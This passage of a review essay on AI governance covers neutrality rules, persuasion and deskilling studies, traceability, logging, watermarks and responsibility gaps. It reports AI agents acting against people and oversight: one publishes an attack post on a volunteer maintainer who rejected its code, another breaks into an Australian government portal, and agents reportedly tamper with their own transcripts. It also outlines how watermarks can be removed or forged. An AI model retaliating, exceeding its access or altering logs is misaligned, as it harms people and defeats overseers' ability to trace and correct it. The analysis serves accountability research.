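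This is good evidence that opponents can agree on what a fair answer looks like. It does not refute the impossibility argument, because treating equal approval as the goal is itself a value judgement. Stray and colleagues also left out purely factual disputes, for good reason. If half the public believed a false claim, the answer with the most equal approval might avoid correcting it. Their definition suits questions about what a society should do, but a developer needs a separate standard of accuracy for factual questions.

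### Governments that set standards for content

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate what companies offer to the public, and a rule that did so would be hard to defend against the constitutional protection of free speech.

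The implementing guidance from the White House budget office, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does not define neutrality further. It relies mainly on documents from sellers. Every seller must supply its usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests such as paired requests, and any changes the seller made to satisfy a foreign government. The agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

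Asking for documents is reasonable because the rule concerns what developers intended, and outputs alone cannot prove intent. If a model leans left because its raters did, the developer may not have intended the slant, so an agency could find a clear slant without finding a violation. The rule also exempts judgements that users can readily see, so a seller can comply by disclosing a slant, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call transparency.

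Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that month and heavily revised it in June. The changes followed substantial objections from industry, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that models produce probable answers and cannot guarantee accurate ones. It asked for the clause to require commercially reasonable efforts instead. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that large technology firms were still objecting to the "unbiased AI principles" in August.

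EPIC, an American privacy group, and its partners object that the draft let the government test models with its own benchmarks against an undefined standard. An administration could use that discretion to punish companies it dislikes. Such a motive is plausible, since Trump called Anthropic "woke" in 2026 during a dispute over military use of its models and temporarily ordered agencies to stop using them. Publishing the test questions and the pass mark in advance would reduce the risk, though developers could then train their models to pass.

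GSA issued its AI acquisition policy for immediate use around the start of October 2026, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon issued guidance for its own buyers later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The White House guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

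China regulates the content that models may produce for the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. They also prohibit false information and discrimination. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

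A 2024 technical document sets out the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it should answer, including ones about China's political system and history. A company therefore cannot comply by making its model refuse all political questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

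The Chinese rules are easier to check than the American ones, because an inspector can spot a forbidden statement more easily than a lack of neutrality. This makes them easier to enforce but no fairer, since they require conformity with official values, while the American order is at least nominally neutral. The tests also have the usual weaknesses of evaluation.

### Effects without a wrongful output

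Rules on content apply to one answer at a time, so they can miss the 2016 map's *transformative effects*, changes in people's beliefs, skills or choices that may involve no wrongful output. A student might receive only correct, polite and balanced answers and still learn less. Researchers have measured some of these effects in experiments, but others are still predictions.

The strongest evidence concerns persuasion. In the largest experiments, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

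Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could shift voters' preferences during election campaigns. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition voters were around 10 points.

The participants had agreed to talk with a model that was instructed to persuade them. Few voters would have such a conversation unprompted, so the results show what models can do, but not how much they have changed any election. In ordinary use, people are more likely to encounter slant in everyday answers. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking to a model shifted political attitudes even though nobody intended the model to persuade. It is still unknown whether such shifts last and accumulate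 over years of use.

Skill loss is harder to study because it takes time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. They may have come to rely on the highlighting, but the study was not randomised, and changes in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

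Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of full answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the later harm. The students who did worse had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, and this depended in large part on how the chatbot was designed.

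Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry more broadly that people may feel they know something without having judged it, because a chatbot gives them one fluent answer, while a search engine leaves them to compare documents. They argue for this but do not measure how common it is. Anthropic's constitution says that people also depend on doctors and encyclopaedias without checking them, and that this is healthy as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. It would therefore be useful to measure whether people trust a model less on subjects where it is often wrong.

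Shared models may also make people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more. Leading models also gave similar answers to Barmettler's questionnaire. On his measure, they agreed with one another 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% for Swiss politicians of the same party, and Chinese and Western models did not differ significantly in position.

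Similarity is more serious when models make decisions. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes were independent, a good applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would be one in ten billion. If they all used the same model on the same application, it could be one in ten. Toups and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems for recognising speech, images and text, and found that all the available systems failed on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. Facchini's audit suggests that changing supplier may not help much, since every model he tested favoured founders from elite universities.

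Researchers have less direct evidence from hiring and lending, where companies seldom share their decisions with them. Checking employers one at a time would not reveal whether they all rejected the same people, because each would have the same 10% error rate either way. A regulator would have to follow applicants from one employer to the next.

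## Traceability: from a harm back to its cause

When a regulator learns that ten employers rejected a good applicant, it has to find out which system acted, why it acted as it did, and whose choices led to that. If it finds that all ten employers rent the same model, it has identified the system. But it may still not know what in the application led to the rejections, or whether the fault began with the developer's training or the employers' instructions.

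Kroll, who rejects the idea that AI systems are inscrutable, gives a demanding definition of traceability in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). An organisation must be able to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. He drew his requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools practitioners have.

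Traceability differs from transparency, which concerns what an organisation discloses. A bank could publish a full description of its lending system and still not know which version of the model handled a particular application. If another bank kept exact records that only the regulator could open, its decisions would be traceable but not transparent. A trace also includes more than an explanation. Rerunning an application with a different postcode might explain a refusal, but would not show who decided to give the model postcodes.

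Even a complete trace does not show that anyone acted well. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software written by agents, quotes an international standard that defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as requirements and tests. Records that meet this definition can link a change in a lending model to the manager who approved it without showing whether the approval was sensible.

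### The matplotlib agent

Nguyen and colleagues concluded from a case in February 2026 that accountability is sometimes impossible. The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He had described a small speed improvement and left it for beginners to program, as a way into the project. An account called MJ Rathbun submitted the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the account's profile had the crabs and lobsters associated with OpenClaw, free software for running agents.

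Shambaugh rejected the code because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it in the discussion of the code. Shambaugh recounts in his blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

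The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh points out that readers knew whose reputation was at stake and whom to complain to, whereas nobody knew who was behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked him.

A reader showed him how to collect the account's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. No person works like that, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account. It doesn't show whether someone told the software to attack him.

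The deployer later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts. The deployer had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The deployer supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

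Shambaugh weighed the evidence and could only give odds.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 75% | The research and writing were too fast for a person. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else. |
| The deployer ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The deployer could send messages throughout, waited six days to come forward, and may have invented the account of what happened. |
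| A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people do pose as agents online. |

These estimates are the victim's alone, though he lists the evidence against his preferred explanation as fully as the evidence for it. He thinks the precise answer matters little to the public, because personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace in both cases. It matters more for judging the deployer, who either ordered an attack or failed to supervise a machine.

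Even the identity of the system is only partly known. Shambaugh soon had good reason to think he was dealing with an OpenClaw agent, but OpenClaw is the software around the model. The AI Incident Database entry for *mj rathbun* lists both the deployer and the underlying model as unidentified. The developer whose model wrote the attack therefore cannot use the case to correct that model.

The best clue to why the agent attacked is its "soul document", a plain-English text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The version the deployer published calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and contains the instruction "Don't stand down". But OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the deployer did not know when that instruction had appeared. The attack followed from a careless choice if the deployer wrote it, or from unmonitored drift if the agent added it. A dated history of the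 file, which Shambaugh had requested, would show which happened. The agent's own comments are unreliable evidence, since one implied both that its deployer had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

Several people's choices contributed to the harm. The deployer gave the agent its freedom, OpenClaw's makers supplied a default file and invited agents to rewrite it, and the model developers had not trained their models to refuse. Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" to the person behind the machine. That was true for a volunteer with no legal powers, but GitHub and the model companies probably hold account or payment details, so a court might have been able to obtain the deployer's name. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion applies better to an agent that runs entirely on its deployer's own computer than to this one.

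### A known system and a late warning

A case in June 2026 posed a different difficulty, because the company responsible had records of what its agent had done. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on public models, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

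Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
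| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it was sent |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities learn of the breach |

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 before OpenAI gave a warning. Better records might have shortened the first delay, but the second occurred because OpenAI did not pass on what it already knew. The agency and its government then added more than a week of delay. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer appeared before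 Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

The discovery was slow partly because OpenAI had 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records to check, a review on which it was spending more than $500,000 a day (Kitson, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, 2026). The company estimated that one person reading without sleep would need about 66 million years (凤凰网, *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查*, 2026). OpenAI therefore used AI to search the records, concentrating on those in which a model had visited or changed a website or handled passwords.

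That search was still turning up cases on 29 September, when OpenAI found that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government site in June and obtained unpublished data on bushfires. It was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). Few organisations could afford such a search, and the sites' owners could not have done it because OpenAI held the records.

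### Logs and versions

A log is a dated record of what a system did. An agent's log must cover more than its final outputs. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that investigators can find the step that introduced a problem only if they can see what the agent read from its memory, which files it retrieved and which tools it used.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, which include most software for scoring people's credit, to build in automatic logging. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the logs should let regulators verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose and legal obligations. Companies must generally keep them for at least six months, so a credit applicant who complains after a year may find that the logs have been deleted. Even in Europe, Article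 12 would not clearly have covered either of the two agents above, because contributing code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the Act exempts most testing before release.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets out four levels of record and argues that the Act requires only the lowest.

| Level | What an auditor can do with the record |
|---|---|
| L0 | Monitor the system as a whole, using the Act's technical documentation and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
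| L1 | Recover the steps behind one decision and put them in order |
| L2 | Rerun a chosen step with a different action, keeping the original random draws everywhere else |
| L3 | Attribute the decision in a form that others can contest |

Suppose a lending agent retrieves an applicant's credit history, summarises it and recommends a refusal. An auditor suspects the summary, replaces it with a better one and gets an approval. The original summary may have caused the refusal, or the model may have randomly drawn different words the second time. If the auditor reuses the random draws from the first run, only the summary differs, so any change in the recommendation is due to the summary.

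The paper is right that a sequence of events does not prove a cause, but regulators can often manage with less than L2. An L1 record of the matplotlib agent would have shown whether the deployer sent a message before the attack, which is the main difference between Shambaugh's first two explanations. Replay is also limited in practice, because an auditor can hold a model's random draws fixed but not the websites it visited or the people who answered it.

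A log is only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. The deployer of the matplotlib agent could have edited any log before publishing it. Agents can also interfere with logs, as they did with some of their transcripts in the Hugging Face break-in. A company can reduce this risk by immediately sending each entry to a separate computer that the agent cannot reach. It can also give an outsider a short mathematical fingerprint of each day's log, which would let them detect later changes without reading the contents.

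Version records cover changes to the system itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* calls for records that let an investigator reconstruct who changed which configuration, on which version of the model, with whose approval and for which client. Such records would have shown who wrote "Don't stand down". They take up little space compared with a log of every step, since a soul document or a system prompt is only a page or two long.

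Detailed logs reduce privacy because they contain whatever people typed. A full record of an agent that manages someone's email duplicates their correspondence, including messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Data protection law generally requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, while investigators want it kept in case they need it later. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of the agent's outgoing actions for years and the contents of conversations for only a few months. Investigators would lose some evidence of why the agent acted but could still establish what it did.

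### Tracing the data

In the loan case, the fault may lie in a record the bank bought. *Data provenance* is the history of a piece of data, including where it came from, who changed it and where it went. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a line of research, begun by Singh, Cobbe and Norval, that extends this idea to decisions. They argue that accountability depends on following data across technical and organisational boundaries, and that inspecting the model alone misses much of what matters. A bank with good provenance records could tell the applicant which broker supplied the record of the debt she had already paid off.

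Such records become incomplete when people copy and paste text. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" at his organisation, where staff copied AI-generated content into their work without recording its origin. If a loan officer pastes a chatbot's summary into a customer's file, the next officer may mistake it for a colleague's assessment.

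Provenance records follow the inputs to one decision, but a model also depends on the data that trained it. *Training-data attribution* tries to identify which training examples led to an output. The direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the results, which would cost millions of dollars per example for a large model. *Influence functions*, a tool from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining:

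change in L(q) if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, z is the example to remove, and q is the output to explain. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how training on z changes each parameter, and ∇L(q) shows how the output's loss depends on each one. H measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters move from their trained values. If the result is positive, the output would have been less likely without z.

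A very simple model might predict that a new bank branch will have the average default rate of ten existing branches. Suppose that average is 10%, and one branch has a rate of 28%. If we apply the same reasoning to the prediction instead of the loss, we estimate that removing this branch would lower the prediction by (28 − 10)/10 = 1.8 percentage points, to 8.2%. Recalculating the average from the other nine branches gives 8%.

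The estimate is close because the model is simple. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared estimates for deep neural networks with actual retraining and found that the estimates were often wrong. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so it is far too large to compute exactly for a language model. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used approximations to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many passages. For the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the output's theme rather than its wording.

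Attribution of this kind might show that a model learned to retaliate from thousands of online quarrels, which would help its developer choose better data. But it would not identify anyone Shambaugh could hold responsible, because the people who wrote those quarrels had nothing to do with the agent. The method requires both the parameters and the training data, and most developers publish neither. When a developer has released everything, as the research institute Ai2 has for its OLMo models, outsiders can search the training data for passages that match an output word for word. A match proves only that the model could have copied the passage.

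### Watermarks and identifiers

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. In a scheme published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret key and the preceding fragment of text divide all the possible next fragments into two lists, green and red. The software makes green fragments slightly more likely. If the lists are of equal size, ordinary text contains about half of each. A detector that finds g green fragments in a text of T fragments calculates

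z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 140 green fragments out of 200, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. The chance of ordinary text scoring that high is less than one in 100 million.

A one-word refusal is too short to carry a watermark, but a 1,100-word attack is long enough. In later tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, people paraphrased watermarked text, and the detector could still recognise it after about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Deliberate tampering is a bigger problem. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could spend under $50 to learn enough about several leading schemes to remove or forge a watermark, with an average success rate above 80%. A forged watermark could lead an investigator to blame the wrong company.

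If the output of the models behind MJ Rathbun had carried watermarks, Shambaugh might have learned which company's model wrote the post, but not who the deployer was. A developer could make text traceable to a customer by giving each one a separate watermark key, but it could then also trace any leaflet or anonymous complaint a customer wrote with its model, and a government could demand the customer's name.

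An *agent identifier* is a better tool for finding the deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that an agent present an identifier when it deals with a website or another agent. Somewhat like a number plate, the identifier leads to information about the system and those responsible for it. American federal security standards already contain a similar principle, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, that it should be possible to trace security-relevant actions to the entity "on whose behalf the action is being taken".

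An identifier would have helped in both cases. GitHub could have passed Shambaugh's complaint to MJ Rathbun's deployer on the first day. If OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to everything its test agents sent, Services Australia could have found the company's name in its own server records in June, provided that someone had looked. Something outside the agent has to attach the identifier, because an agent that breaks into a portal might also remove it.

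A registry could issue a number as the identifier, instead of a public name, and reveal the deployer only on a court order, as happens with many anonymous accounts today. This would protect someone who uses an agent to report corruption, as long as the registry was secure and the courts were independent.

Open-weight models limit how well these measures work, because someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software around it and can switch off the logs, leave out the watermark and use no identifier. Shambaugh similarly argues that large companies' self-regulation on safeguards does not cover models on people's own computers. He wants rules on agent identification and ownership, which online platforms would have to enforce. A platform could turn away agents that have no identifier, but an agent can claim to be human. To prevent this, the platform would have to make its users prove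 that they are human, which would burden millions of people to catch a few agents. That requirement may be acceptable for opening a bank account, but it is hard to justify for posting a comment.

### Records that nobody can read

The remedies so far all aim to create or preserve records. In *The Khipu Problem*, Tallam (2026) argues that an institution can keep all its records and still lose the ability to understand them. Khipus are knotted cords on which the Inca recorded information. Many survive, but the practice of reading them has been lost.

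According to Tallam, the same could happen to AI systems whose decisions emerge from several models, tools, databases and people. An organisation might keep every prompt, tool call and approval, yet a later reader could be unable to tell which of them belonged to the same event. Tallam distinguishes this *structurally unreadable* evidence from missing or ambiguous evidence. To judge an event, the reader needs to know who made the request, on what authority the system acted, which version ran, what information it used, ignored or could not reach, and what the outcome was. The reader must be able to recover all this without relying on the memory of people who worked there.

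Suppose an insurer's AI agent denies a claim, and a court examines the denial three years later. The insurer produces the agent's log, a database's log and a manager's approval, which contains only a time and the word "approved". Staff at the time knew the manager had approved only the search, not the denial, but they have since left. Although every document has survived, the court cannot tell whether a person agreed to deny the claim.

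Tallam's paper is a conceptual argument and does not document a case in which this has happened. Some of the evidence it calls unreadable is really missing. If the three logs had shared a case number, and the approval form had stated what the manager was approving, the court would have had its answer. The problem is therefore easier to fix than the comparison with a lost writing system suggests, but only for organisations that record this information from the start, because nobody can reliably add case numbers to 50 petabytes of old records.

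The matplotlib agent illustrates the simpler problem of scattered evidence. Several model companies, GitHub and the deployer each held part of the evidence, and no institution was responsible for combining it. In the Medicare case, one company held the transcripts but had to rely on AI to read them. An investigator who relies on AI in this way must also check how much it misses, for instance by hiding known incidents in the records and counting how many the AI finds.

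Tallam proposes that systems issue a "receipt" linking the relevant records for each important action, and that institutions keep workspaces where later readers can follow those records. A regulator could easily test whether a particular organisation needs this by giving a year-old case file to someone who had never worked on the system and asking them to work out what happened and who approved it.

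## Responsibility gaps: from a cause to someone to blame

Even complete records may not identify anyone who deserves blame. Suppose the matplotlib agent's logs proved that its deployer neither ordered nor foresaw the attack. The cause would be clear, but people could still disagree about whether the deployer was at fault or merely unlucky. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where blame for a harm seems appropriate but nobody meets the conditions for it. Compensating the victim does not by itself close the gap, because a law can make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

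### Machines that learn

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose argument has four steps.

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of machines that learn lack this knowledge and control for some of what the machines do.
3. The machine is not a suitable target for blame either.
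4. For some harms, therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

An ordinary machine's operating manual sets out what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

Some accidents are nobody's fault, even without machine learning. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. In his second example, the vehicle has a program that learns from the vehicle's video which ground is easy to cross, and it drives itself into the hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle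 relied on experience it gained on Mars.

Another of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's performance will approach the best possible over time. Matthias answers that a statistical fact does not establish who is responsible for this particular wait. Better programming could not have removed all such errors either, because the lift learns by trial and error.

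Matthias rejects two simple ways to avoid the responsibility gap. The first, requiring an expert to check every output, would defeat the purpose of a system that detects lung cancer in places with no pathologist. The second is to give up learning machines, but he thinks society depends on them too much to do that.

Unlike the lift, most current language models have parameters that stay fixed while people use them, so a developer can test the same model that it will release. But the developer cannot predict from tests what the model will do in every case, so the second step of the argument still partly holds. Agents are closer to the lift, since some keep notes or rewrite their own instructions as they work.

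### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Matthias largely assumes that nobody can blame the machine. Sparrow (2007) argues for this in *Killer Robots* with the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge.

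Sparrow first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. An autonomous weapon can also, by definition, make choices that its programmers did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The officer who sent the weapon seems a better candidate for blame, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does.

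The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering that matters morally. Destroying the machine would count as punishment only if we would feel we had wronged it if we learned it was innocent. We would have to mourn the death of such a machine as we do a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

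He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be fully responsible. He also holds that respect for an enemy requires someone to be responsible for each death. Using such weapons is therefore unfair to the victims if nobody is held responsible, and unfair to the commander if he or she is blamed for the actions of a weapon that commanders cannot control.

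This argument applies only to machines that make their own decisions in some strong sense, and Sparrow leaves open when machines would do so. It doesn't cover the weapons of 2007, which he considered similar to other long-range weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also challenges the claim that there would be nobody to punish. But Sparrow raises a more immediate worry about pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

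### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all played some part in the accidents.

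A responsibility gap can arise without a computer when many people contribute to a harm. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* describes a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual seriously enough at fault.

A responsibility gap can also arise in a very small group. The survey describes a firm whose three-member committee will cut pay to fund a safety measure only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. The questions might be these:

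| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can staff afford the cut? | Supports the cut overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The cut goes ahead |

Every member opposed the pay cut, and each can show that their own votes were consistent. A bank could approve a lending system in the same way, with separate teams signing off on the data, the model and the legal checks.

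Matthias's gap, unlike the problem of many hands, would remain even if one person did all the work. Someone who wrote the Therac-25's faulty software, left out the hardware safety locks and dismissed early reports of overdoses would plainly be to blame, so the difficulty in that case came from dividing the work. But one person could have built, programmed and launched the Mars vehicle and still have had no way to foresee the hole. Companies can reduce the problem of many hands by giving one person the authority and duty to oversee the whole project, but this does not make a machine's behaviour more predictable.

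### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the responsibility gap is a set of problems, of which Matthias described only the first.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame for a harm | Nobody could have foreseen that the lift would strand the executive |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand their own conduct and explain it to others | A loan officer follows a recommendation and cannot say why she refused the applicant |
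| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get reasons for official decisions | A benefits office cannot tell a claimant why its system stopped her payments |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties towards a system, and their ability and motivation to fulfil them | The developer thinks that safety checks are the deployer's job, and the deployer thinks the opposite |

The list is useful because the gaps have different remedies. Better explanations would help the loan officer and the claimant but would not give the executive someone to blame. The gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong, and an organisation can narrow it by training people and telling them their duties.

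*Responsibility Gaps* objects that the four problems have too little in common to share a name, and that solving the other three could still leave no one to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. These disputes are mainly about labels, but they matter to regulators, who might otherwise require explanations and think they had also solved the problem of blame.

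### Blame for releasing the machine

Many critics reject the claim that makers and operators lack the control that blame requires. A person who releases a machine she knows she cannot predict may be to blame for releasing it. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who designs, builds and operates an autonomous vehicle alone. If she makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks and the vehicle injures bystanders, its autonomy clearly does not excuse her.

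Gaps can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs asks those who believe in gaps to describe such a case where a person would be to blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but not if an autonomous one did. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that gaps exist at all. In their view, a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

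Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that Königs underestimates autonomy. He argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, so it makes no sense to blame an engineer for failing to. This reply is weak, because being unable to limit a machine's danger is a good reason not to release the machine. Champagne himself says that society must put pressure on developers before release.

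A better reply uses the case of a careful developer. Suppose a hospital's AI system passes every reasonable test and makes fewer dosing errors than nurses do, but one day it ignores a clear allergy warning and a patient dies. A nurse who did that would be to blame. The developer and the hospital knew that the system would eventually make a fatal mistake, but they had good reason to believe that more patients would die without it. This case fits the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, reported in *Responsibility Gaps*, that a gap exists when nobody is responsible for what a machine did, although a person who had done the same would have been.

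Königs objects that this comparison depends on which person we imagine, since an exhausted nurse in a badly run ward might have an excuse too. The hospital case still shows that a gap is possible, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias described, because it closes as soon as someone shows that the tests were inadequate or the risk too high. Few developers of general-purpose models can show how often their models fail in a given use, so few can claim that their tests were adequate and the risk acceptable.

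### Many hands again

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed new gap is always one of two older problems, depending on what we think an AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should treat it as we treat a responsible collective, such as a company. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or not an agent at all, only the people around it can be responsible, and the gap is the problem of many hands.

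The hospital case is a problem for this argument. If one careful person had built, tested and installed the system, nobody else could share the blame, yet we would still hesitate to blame her for the death. In practice, though, almost every AI system involves a developer, a deployer and data suppliers, so regulators will usually face the problem of many hands whether or not the argument succeeds.

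Llorca Albareda accepts that AI adds something to the older problem. It gives people new things to be responsible for, namely large datasets and training criteria, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

### Whether the gap matters

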